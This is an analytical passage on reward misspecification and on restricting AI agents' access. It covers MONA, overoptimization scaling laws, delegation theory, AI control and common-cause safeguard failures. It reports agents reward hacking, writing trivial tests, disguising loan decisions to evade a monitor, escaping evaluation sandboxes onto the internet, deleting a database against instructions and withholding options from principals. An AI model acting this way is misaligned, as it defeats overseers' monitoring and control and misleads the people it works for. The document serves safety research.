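| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| All four measures | 0.8% |

The agents completed 83.2 per cent of tasks in the basic environment and 82.8 per cent in the tightened one. The difference was not statistically significant, so the limits seem to have had little effect on task completion here. The measures also seem to complement each other. If each had removed its share of exploits independently of the rest, about 1.3 per cent of runs would still have contained one.

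Of these limits, the one on files is the closest to least privilege. Agents could see a read-only folder with the inputs for the current step, a folder for their results and a folder for rough work. The other folders in the task area were absent. Someone who sets up an environment this way doesn't have to know that an answer file exists, or guess what an agent would do with it.

Thaman's experiment is only indirect evidence about harms that nobody has identified, because Thaman already knew what kinds of exploit to look for. The software that counted exploits checked for six known categories. A manual check of 50 runs that it hadn't flagged found no missed exploits, but an entirely new kind of exploit could have got past the limits without being counted. Thaman treats the reported rates as lower bounds and expects each further tightening of the limits to help less as models find subtler exploits.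 All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

The benchmark's results are also a reason to remove access even from agents that have behaved well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, but used them in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of runs, respectively, when the honest solution took more work. The opportunities for exploits were the same in both versions. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

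### Shortening an agent's plans

Designers can also limit how far ahead an agent plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way of doing this that they developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

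MONA trains it to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still carry out long tasks, but it gains nothing from a step whose usefulness only the agent can see.

MONA targets reward hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check now to collect an undeserved reward later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the immediate ones. They compared the two methods in three settings.

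In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

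In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the new text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for some nationalities and to base its decision on the tone. It rarely triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its score.

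The third setting was a grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent pushed a block in front of the camera and then collected the reward for both blocks. With MONA, it pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers gave the agent a longer planning horizon, it blocked the camera again.

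This is better evidence that a restriction can stop a harm nobody has identified. Both methods received the same feedback, which contained nothing about trivial tests, and the monitor could not detect the slanted summaries. The researchers had designed the settings to invite these hacks but did not pass that knowledge on to the agent. However, the settings were small. The two that used language models had only two steps each, and the model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old.

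The result also depends on how the overseer forms the estimate. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's score as the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would decide by nationality.

MONA would do little to protect the archive. Switching off the basement fans takes one step and lowers the energy bill immediately, and an overseer who has never heard of the archive has no reason to disapprove. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent single-step hacks. MONA would be more useful for protecting the owners' measurements. For example, an agent could place a small heater beside a thermostat and then neglect the rest of the office for weeks. Placing the heater earns nothing immediately, and an overseer would see no reason to reward it.

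Limiting the horizon requires no knowledge of what is valuable, but the approval depends on the overseer's judgement. MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

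Another method removes an agent's incentive to influence a particular variable, but designers have to realize that the variable needs protection and name it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a recommendation system that could earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. Its designers mark those tastes as "delicate", without having to decide which tastes are good. They train the system on the reward it would earn if the tastes had developed as they would under some default behaviour, so it gains nothing by changing them.

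Path-specific objectives wouldn't protect the archive even if the owners named it. They remove an agent's incentive to use a variable as a means to something else, but the heating agent has no such incentive to make the records damp. It switches off the fans to save electricity, and the damp is a by-product. The method is therefore safe only if by-products are unlikely to harm the variable.

### When a permitted action does the harm

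An agent confined to the office floors can no longer affect the archive through the fans, but it can still damage the records. Suppose it controls only the radiators there, including those in a ground-floor corridor directly above the archive. The corridor isn't an office, so the agent saves money by leaving it cold, and the archive loses heat through the corridor floor and cools from 18 to 12 degrees. Cold air can hold less water vapour than warm air, so even though the amount of water in the air hasn't changed, the relative humidity rises from 50 to about 74 per cent, at which mould can start to grow on paper.

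An agent can also act through other people. Suppose the owners let the agent only read the electricity meters and send email. It correctly tells the maintenance contractor by email that the basement fans use 9 per cent of the building's electricity and that no office depends on them. The contractor has never heard of the archive either, so they switch the fans off.

Security specialists distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions cover what it may do directly, while authority covers everything it can cause, including through other programs that respond to it. The owners gave this agent permission only to read meters and send email, but its authority includes whatever the readers of its emails are willing to do.

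The owners could let the agent write only to them, or have someone approve each message. This would stop it from sending insults or disclosing passwords, but it wouldn't reliably stop the message about the fans, because an owner who has forgotten the archive would see a sensible suggestion. A filter for outgoing mail has the same weakness, since its designers have to know what to look for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that using such a filter as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning may teach an agent to disguise what it sends.

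Some agents can cause harm through the same actions their job requires, so no limit on their tools can prevent the harm and still let them do the job. A recommendation system, for example, has to rank posts, and it affects community well-being by ranking them. Even if its designers disconnected it from everything else, it could still reduce D to zero.

### Channels that nobody knew about

Access limits can also fail because an agent has access that its designers believe they have removed. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most of its tests, from one another. It had also tested and validated the agents' environment. But the agents were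 allowed to use an internal service for installing software, and flaws in that service that OpenAI did not know about let them reach both the internet and each other.

OpenAI had some warning, because one of its teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the company rebuilt the service, tightened access to it and resumed the tests. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet on July 8, the day it recorded the rebuild as complete. The people in charge of the repair had not yet understood what the earlier activity meant for containment.

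*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simpler mistake. Anthropic assumed that the test environments of an outside partner, Irregular, had no internet access, and told its models so. A misconfiguration had left the environments online, and neither company knew. In six test runs, models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. For most of each run, they treated what they found as part of the exercise, so the designers' false belief about internet access had also made the agents less cautious.

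Anthropic found the six runs by reviewing 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Testing the connection directly would have been much more efficient, because a machine that is supposed to be offline can try to load a public web page, and one success would reveal the error. Anthropic says that carefully validating every access path beforehand would have helped. The same connection test might have found nothing at OpenAI, where the channel ran through a service that the agents had permission to use.

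Unlike in the archive case, people at both companies already knew that the harm in question, breaking into other organizations' systems, was something to avoid. They didn't know that their agents could reach those systems.

### Whether channels are easier to find than values

Designers who restrict an agent's access do not have to know everything that is valuable, but they do have to know what the agent can affect and how. The owners can protect the archive without knowing that it exists if they know every way the agent could change conditions in the basement. Restricting access is therefore a better remedy for unknown omissions than completing the objective only if the ways an agent can affect things are easier to list and test than values are.

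Limiting an agent's channels of influence may be easier than listing everything it could harm, because closing a channel protects everything beyond it. An agent with no influence over a basement can't harm the archive, the electrical cabinets or anything else there. Many channels are also parts of systems that people built, so engineers can consult wiring diagrams and configuration files. They can trace the cables without knowing what the owners care about, and two engineers with different values can agree on whether a cable is connected.

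Designers can block every route to a resource without listing the routes. Suppose an agent can contact ten internal services, each of which can pass data to all the others and to the internet. The agent then has 9,864,101 routes to the internet that use no service twice, including the direct one. Every route ends with one of 11 links to the internet, ten from the services and one from the agent itself, so cutting those 11 links blocks every route. There is no comparable shortcut for completing an objective. Giving weight to one variable protects another only if the two happen to be connected. For example, giving weight to dry offices also protects an archive if the same fans dry both.

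Channels are also easier to test. A tester who gets through a supposedly closed channel knows at once that it is open, so a company can automate the search. OpenAI says it is investing in using its own models to continuously test the boundaries of its isolated environments. A search for omitted variables lacks this immediate confirmation, because someone still has to recognize that a suggested variable matters.

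However, a list of channels can also have unknown omissions. The 11 links are only the ones in the diagram, and such diagrams don't show software flaws, misconfigurations or heat that passes through a floor. Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement, because proving a system secure requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. They reported that testers had found unauthorized ways into every one of a large number of general-purpose systems. Their paper is from 1975, but the incidents at OpenAI show that the difficulty remains.

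An agent's abilities also affect which channels it can use. This year's agent may find a flaw that last year's could not, so a test result applies only to agents about as capable as the testers. Designers also often can't cut every link, because the job depends on some of them. For example, OpenAI's agents needed to install software, so the service they used for this had its own internet connection. In the appendix to *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that designers can draw a safe boundary around a general-purpose agent's actions, because there are usually very many ways to do the same thing in the real world.

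Channels seem easier to find than values when an agent has a narrow job and few connections, and when testers at least as capable as the agent can attack its boundaries before it starts work. The heating agent could meet these conditions if it controlled only a few radiators and sent no messages, though someone would still have to consider the heat that passes through the floor. The advantage shrinks as an agent's work depends more on other people. To list an email's possible effects, the owners would have to predict what each reader will do and what those actions will affect, which takes about as much foresight as remembering the archive.

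## How much to restrict when the harm is unknown

The owners of the office building either connect their agent to the basement fans or they don't. Many other limits come in degrees, such as how long an agent may run, how much it may spend, or how far its behaviour may drift from that of an earlier system. If designers set such a limit too tight, the agent achieves little, and if they set it too loose, the agent can drive down variables that nobody thought of. Finding the best setting between these extremes takes some of the knowledge that the designers lack.

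### A distance limit in the running example

Suppose the designers of the recommendation system keep the proxy A + B but forbid the agent to move the system further than a distance r from its starting state, (2, 2, 6, 6). Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all four attributes. Within that distance, the agent picks the state with the highest proxy score. The last two columns give true utility if community well-being, D, has a weight of 1 or 3:

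| Limit r | State (A, B, C, D) | A + B | A + B + C | Utility, weight 1 | Utility, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | (3.41, 3.41, 6, 6) | 6.83 | 12.83 | 18.83 | 30.83 |
| 4 | (4.73, 4.73, 5.26, 5.26) | 9.46 | 14.72 | 19.97 | 30.49 |
| 8 | (6.56, 6.56, 2.65, 2.65) | 13.11 | 15.76 | 18.41 | 23.70 |
| 11.1 or more | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

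Up to a limit r of about 2.5, the agent spends only the part of the budget that the starting state leaves unused, so D doesn't change. Beyond that, the agent can raise A and B only by lowering C and D. If D has a weight of 1, the best limit is 4.47, which takes the agent to (5, 5, 5, 5), and the agent does net harm only when r is above 10. If D has a weight of 3, the best limit is about 2.5, and the agent does net harm when r is above 5.9.

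Designers who watch only the proxy see it rise in every row, so they have no reason to set a limit. Designers who also track content diversity, C, do a little better, because they find that A + B + C peaks at a limit of about 7.3 and would choose that limit. This raises the value to users from 16 to 18.97 if D has a weight of 1, but lowers it from 28 to 25.30 if D has a weight of 3, even though the designers used everything they knew to set the limit.

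The table also makes restriction look safer than it would be, because its limit covers D, which the designers don't know about. If they measured distance in A, B and C alone, the agent could take everything from D by the time r reached 5.2.

When the limit does cover D, D can fall by at most r, so the loss from D is at most r times its weight, even if designers don't know what D is. If they are confident that no variable they missed has a weight above 5, a limit of 1 keeps the loss from any single missing variable to at most 5 points. They should probably not assume a low maximum weight, because the business students whom Bond and colleagues studied rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had listed.

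### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues give the name Goldilocks' Law to their result that a poor proxy can still be useful to a sufficiently limited agent.

They start from the policies that would do best on average if one knew nothing about the environment or the designers' wishes. P₀ is the distribution that picks one of these policies at random, and V₀ is the true value it achieves on average. The agent then chooses its own distribution P over policies to maximize

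λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P departs from P₀. The parameter λ represents optimization pressure. When λ is close to 0, the agent behaves almost exactly as P₀ does, and as λ grows, it comes closer to maximizing the proxy outright.

The theorem shows that for any positive number of bits K, however small, some proxy containing at most K bits of information about the true reward, combined with some λ above 0, yields an expected true value above V₀. The only substantial condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value despite looking equally good beforehand, since otherwise choosing among them would achieve nothing.

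An invented example illustrates how this works. Suppose 1,000 plans look equally good to someone who knows nothing. Of these, 500 are useless, with a true value and a proxy score of 0. Another 499 are good, with a true value and a proxy score of 0.5. The last is a disaster with a true value of −1, but the proxy gives it a score of 1. The agent that maximizes the expression above picks each plan with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of λ times its proxy score:

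| λ | Average proxy score | Average true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.99 | −0.97 | 98% |

Optimizing the proxy a little helps because the proxy scores most plans accurately and the disastrous plan is too rare to matter. Optimizing it harder favours the highest-scoring plan, which is the only one whose score is badly wrong.

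The theorem shows only that a good combination of proxy and pressure exists. It does not cover every proxy, since one that ranked plans in exactly the wrong order would do harm at any λ above 0. It also does not guarantee a gain of any particular size or provide a way to calculate λ. In the example, the best λ depends on how bad the disaster is and how high it scores on the proxy, and designers who have never thought of the disaster know neither. They would see only the second column, where the values increase from top to bottom.

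Designers may not be able to avoid disaster by increasing the pressure gradually and stopping at the first sign of trouble, because the chance of disaster in the example goes from 2 to 98 per cent when λ only quadruples. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported similar shifts in trained agents. As the agents became more capable, their behaviour sometimes changed abruptly and their true reward dropped.

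### Overoptimization in language models

Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to give answers that score well on it, or select the answers that do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, so that they could measure true reward without asking people to judge each answer. They used the gold model's judgements to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized answers against those proxies.

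The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. When the system generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy model and the data behind it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a slightly different formula.

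A designer who knew α and β could stop optimizing at the peak, but Gao and colleagues could estimate them only because they had the gold score. Developers of a real system could instead collect new ratings from people, which would reveal a decline in anything the raters notice but would not reveal an omission that the raters had also missed.

Fixing one known fault may not remove the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Such training can favour long answers, so the researchers added a correction for length. The correction changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but it did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

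Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a way to set the limit without a gold score. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant. With M comparisons between answers and a divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original policy is at most

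σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The data therefore limit how much optimization is justified, and designers should let K grow roughly with the logarithm of pM. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons justify a divergence of about 8.7 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). Ten times as many comparisons justify 11.0 nats and raise the greatest possible gain by only 12 per cent. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results.

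This is progress towards a usable rule, because a designer can count comparisons. However, like the bound on how many bits a safe objective needs, the rule depends on the amount of data, whatever the data are about. If designers collected ten times as many judgements about the tone of a chatbot's answers, they would raise the limit from 8.7 to 11.0 nats, even though they had learned nothing about any harm that the raters overlook.

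### Large errors within a small divergence

A limit on divergence assumes that an agent has to change its behaviour a lot to do much damage. Gao and colleagues warned that a very small but well-targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially. They also found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than picking the best of n answers for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

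The distortion that a small divergence can cause depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Suppose the proxy score equals the true value plus an error. If the errors under the original policy follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within K nats of the original can raise the average error by at most √(2K). With K at 0.128, that is about 0.51.

Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but not vanishingly so. For example, let the chance of an error above t be 1/t², for any t of at least 1. The agent could behave as before 99 per cent of the time and otherwise give only answers with an error above 10,000, which the original policy produces once in 100 million tries. The divergence is

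0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁸) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/(1 − 10⁻⁸)) = 0.128 nats,

and the average proxy score rises by about 200. If the agent instead gives answers with an error above a million, but only once in a thousand tries, the divergence falls to 0.020 nats and the proxy score rises by about 2,000. By continuing in this way, the agent can push the proxy score as high as it likes while its divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso make this argument in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).

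If the errors are unrelated to the true value, such an agent is useless but not especially harmful, since it behaves like the original policy nearly all the time. Omitting a variable can make the agent more harmful, because the answers the proxy overrates most may be the ones that most damage that variable. Even if only one answer in a thousand is disastrous, that may be too many.

Gao and colleagues prove that under the mildest assumptions about errors, where the true reward and the error are independent and both normal, true reward keeps rising with the proxy score. If the reward and the error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward. But in their experiments the gold score, which stands in for true reward, fell. Either the errors had a less favorable distribution or there was some other problem, and the experiments don't show which. Designers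 will find it hard to check the tail of their own proxy's errors, because the largest errors occur in rare cases where designers have little data and may not recognize the harm.

### Limits in delegation theory

Since around 1980, economists have studied how much freedom to give an agent. In a delegation problem, a principal decides which actions to allow, and a better-informed agent picks one of them. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who has no idea how likely different circumstances are.

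In this model, the agent observes a number θ between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action to equal θ, while the agent wants θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action and θ, and she judges a rule by the largest loss it could lead to. For the office building, θ could be how dry the outside air is, and the action could be how far to turn down the basement fans. The drier the air, the further the owners would want to turn the fans down if they had the archive in mind. The agent always wants to turn them down further because its objective includes only the electricity bill.

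With a fixed list of permitted actions, the principal can do no better than one of two extremes. If b is at most 0.5, she may as well allow every action from 0 to 1, and her worst-case loss is then b². If b is larger, she should allow only the action 0.5, and her worst-case loss is 0.25. A partial restriction gives no better guarantee than full freedom, because whenever the list leaves the agent a useful choice, in some circumstances the agent will get exactly what it wants or something worse for her.

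The choice between these extremes depends on b, which includes the archive. Owners who have forgotten the archive might believe that b is 0.1 and give the agent full freedom. If b is actually 0.8, their worst-case loss is 0.64, whereas a fixed setting would have limited it to 0.25.

The principal can do better by choosing the permitted actions at random. If b is 0.5, for example, she can allow only the action 0.25 with probability one third, and anything from 0.5 to 1 otherwise. The single action does badly when θ is high and the range does badly when θ is low, so mixing them lowers the worst-case expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best rule, which lowers it to about 0.167, always allows a default action of 0.41 and never allows anything between 0.41 and 0.59. Above this gap, it sometimes allows a range of actions with random endpoints. The agent therefore keeps to the default unless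 circumstances favour a large change.

He and colleagues also prove that the principal doesn't need to know the exact bias. If she knows only that it lies between 0 and some maximum, the rule for that maximum is still best. Knowing this range requires much less than knowing what she left out, but she still has to know in which direction the agent errs, and her maximum has to allow for things she has never considered.

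The model has only one decision, but most AI agents make many. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) shows that, under certain symmetry conditions, a principal who knows nothing about how the circumstances of different decisions relate can set a separate rule for each decision. Setting rules separately would make the task much simpler, but the principal in that paper fully knows both her own preferences and the agent's.

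### When the agent knows options that the designers don't

The principal in these models knows every action she could permit. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) study a principal who is unaware of some of them. The agent can tell her about further options before she decides which actions to permit, and it may benefit from withholding some.

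In one version of their model, the agent wants the action to equal θ, and the principal wants it to be lower by β. Suppose β is 0.2 and all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A principal who knew every option would permit any action up to 0.6. If she starts out unaware of the middle of the range, the agent does best to tell her about everything except the actions between 0.43 and 0.77. She still wants to use what the agent knows, so she permits everything up to 0.43 and also 0.77, the closest action above 0.6 that she knows about. She would have refused 0.77 if she had known about the moderate actions, and her expected loss is about a quarter higher than if she had known every option.

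An agent controlling ventilation could do something similar by asking the owners to choose between running the fans at full power and switching them off at weekends, without mentioning half power. Auster and Pavoni report survey evidence from about 1,400 Italian retail investors that fits this pattern. Less knowledgeable investors received shorter menus of financial products and saw the products as more extreme.

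A permit list still has an advantage over a list of prohibitions here, because the agent has to mention an option before it can use it. If the principal only lists what she forbids, the agent is already allowed to do anything she hasn't thought of, so it has no reason to tell her about it.

*Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) describes how to get such an agent to disclose everything. The decision maker commits to a contract and promises to replace it only if the agent agrees. In the paper's example, an investor who doesn't know about exchange-rate risk picks an asset worth 3 to him and 2 to his broker. If the broker explained the risk, he would switch to a plan worth 5 to him and 1 to her, so she keeps quiet. If he has promised not to leave her worse off, he can instead choose a plan worth 4 to him and 3 to her, so she gains by telling him.

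This promise is hard to reconcile with restriction, because designers would be agreeing not to tighten an agent's limits in response to what it tells them, unless they compensated it some other way. If the heating agent revealed that the basement held an archive, the owners would want to take the fans away from it immediately.

These models assume an agent that deliberately manages what the principal knows, and it is unclear how many AI agents do this. They also concern actions that the principal is unaware of, not consequences. The owners know that someone can switch off the fans but not what that would do to the archive, and a permit list can't supply that knowledge.

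### What limits cost, and why they loosen

Every limit sacrifices some value. In the running example with a weight of 1 on D, the value is 18.83 out of a possible 20 under a limit of 2, and 16 if all change is forbidden. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and they call reducing risk without this sacrifice an important open problem.

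Designers can usually measure what a tighter limit sacrifices more easily than what it protects. Reducing the limit from 8 to 2 lowers the proxy from 13.11 to 6.83, which for the recommendation system means less revenue and engagement every day. The lower limit also protects D, but D doesn't appear in any of the designers' reports. Anyone who proposes loosening the limit can therefore cite the gain in the proxy, while a colleague who objects can only say that something might go wrong.

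Suppose the designers start with a limit of 2 and raise it by 1 every three months unless someone reports a problem. If D has a weight of 1, the third increase takes them past the best setting, and the ninth leaves users worse off than before they had the agent. The designers' own data never gives them a reason to stop, and each quarter without a reported problem makes the next increase look safer. The automatic adjustment that Overman and Bayati tested would loosen a penalty in much the same way.

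Gao and colleagues' experiments include a small, harmless example of removing a limit that showed no benefit. They penalized the language model for diverging from its original policy and found that the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they set it to zero in their other experiments. That was reasonable because they had the gold score and could check that they were losing nothing. A developer without a gold score could see the same lack of benefit even when the penalty was protecting something unmeasured.

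People sometimes carry on despite a warning, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in, but that was a familiar kind of harm that a monitoring tool could detect. When a limit guards against a harm nobody has thought of, people will get no warning.

Designers could make the benefit of a limit easier to see by loosening it for only some users. If the recommendation system runs with a limit of 8 in one city and 2 in another, and people in the first city start to leave, the designers have evidence of harm before they know that D exists. They would need to run the comparison long enough for the harm to appear, and D would have to affect something they record. The owners of a single building with a single archive can't do this because they have nothing to compare it with.

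## Using both remedies together

Designers can use completion and restriction together. The owners of the office building could add air quality and noise to their agent's objective and also keep the agent away from the basement fans. The archive then survives if either remedy protects it. Using both helps more if the remedies tend to fail on different occasions.

### How the two remedies fail

An incomplete objective is hard to notice because the agent's score keeps rising while the omitted variable falls. A broken restriction can be easier to notice because a computer can record an attempt to cross a boundary even if nobody knows what the boundary protects. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now halts any flagged process that its staff can't clear as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Staff can apply that rule without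 a list of what is valuable. But an action that the designers permitted sets off no alarm, even if it does damage.

Designers can rewrite an objective or withdraw a permission in minutes, but neither restores what the agent has already destroyed. An explainer on AI agents from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, mentions an agent that deleted a software company's live database despite explicit instructions to get human approval first. If the agent had lacked permission to delete anything, ignoring the instruction would have done no harm. If a restriction turns out to be too tight, designers lose some time or revenue, but they can nearly always undo the mistake by relaxing it.

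Both remedies are harder to make work with more capable agents. A stronger agent reduces an omitted variable faster and further, although it may also have a better idea of what people would have wanted. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* argues that the main difficulty with restriction is strategies that humans could not have thought of beforehand or could not recognize as harmful while they were under way. He expects that blocking such strategies in very capable systems would require superhuman help from AI. Carlsmith is concerned with AIs that seek power, but the heating agent could pose a modest version of the same problem. A simple program would try only the controls that the owners gave it, but a capable one might work out that the lifts share a network with the fans and control the fans through that network.

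Restricting an agent works better than completing its objective when designers want one repair to help prevent later problems too. If the owners add humidity to the objective, they protect the records from damp but not from a leaking pipe. If they cut the agent off from the basement, they also protect whatever they store there next year. Designers get this wider protection by cutting a connection, but not by patching a flaw in it. OpenAI found this when its agents got back onto the internet after a repair.

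So restricting an agent can make up for some of the weaknesses of completing its objective, but a harmful action that the designers permitted is as hard to see and undo as a gap in the objective.

### Safeguards that don't rely on the objective

Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast it with looking for one technique dependable enough to use alone. They give the example of nuclear plants, which need reliable reactors but also surveillance and emergency plans in case the reactors fail. The idea is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese, in which each slice is a safeguard and an accident happens only where the holes line up.

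The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes AI developers adopting this strategy, with safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced work on monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training.

Researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research introduced the more specific idea of AI control in 2023. *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when its goals are badly wrong. Researchers test for this by measuring whether a model can get around the safeguards, not whether it is inclined to. CSET calls alignment the first line of defense, because it aims to stop agents from attempting harm, and control the second, because it aims to stop them from succeeding.

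Designers can apply both remedies without knowing what they left out of the objective. For example, if a test shows that the heating agent could not change conditions in the basement even if it tried as hard as it could, then it can't damage the archive there as a by-product of saving electricity.

But the people who run such a test have to decide what counts as damage. If they ask the agent to steal data and disable alarms, and it fails, they learn little about whether it could cause mould. Safeguards that monitor for suspicious behaviour can miss this kind of harm too, because the heating agent has nothing to hide and switching off a fan to save money looks like good work. CSET notes that control researchers concentrate on agents that covertly pursue unwanted goals. Their techniques can also help with unsafe behaviour that developers neglected to test for.

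### When safeguards fail for the same reason

Suppose completion and restriction each leave a variable unprotected 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of cases. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure, would all fail only once in ten billion cases. If the ten always failed together, the chance of all ten failing would still be 10 per cent, and nine of them would add no protection.

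Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when several components fail for one shared reason, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such events can defeat redundancy. The nuclear industry has had guidance on modelling them since 1975. A simple method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them, while the rest are independent. For two safeguards that each fail with probability q, the chance that both fail is roughly

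βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q at 0.1 and β at 0.3, this is

0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 = 0.0349,

or about 3.5 per cent, three and a half times the figure for independent safeguards. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only to 0.03 + 0.07³, or 3.03 per cent, whereas a third independent one would have lowered 1 per cent to 0.1.

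An unknown omission is a likely shared cause of failure, because a designer who has never thought of a variable may also miss the channel through which the agent could affect it. Suppose 100 variables matter in the office building, and the owners have thought of 90. They write those 90 into the objective, then ask how the agent could damage each one and close every channel they find. Unless one of those closures happens to protect another variable too, the agent can still damage all ten variables missing from the objective. Both remedies then fail for the same 10 per cent of variables, so β is in effect 1 and restriction has added nothing.

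The owners would do better to draw up the restriction without looking at their list of values. If they permit only what the job requires, the ten variables left exposed will depend less on which ten they forgot, and the two sets might have only one in common. The overlap will probably still be greater than chance, because an engineer is unlikely to ask whether a cold corridor floor cools the room below unless something in that room matters.

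### Evidence that safeguards share weaknesses

Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques for training safe AI systems against seven conditions that might make the techniques fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or an AI that pretends to share its trainers' goals. They judged that training a model on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the conditions. Training a model on another AI's ratings and training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor are both vulnerable to the same five, and also to collusion between the AIs. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalizes from its training in a dangerous way.

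Some pairs of safety techniques share far fewer failure conditions than others. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, while representation engineering adjusts how a model represents concepts internally. According to Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

These judgements come from reading the literature, not from measurement, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. It covers only methods that shape what an AI does by training or design and excludes monitoring and control, so it can't show whether completion and restriction fail together. The seven conditions also don't include a variable that nobody thought of, which would probably threaten most of the techniques that depend on human judgement.

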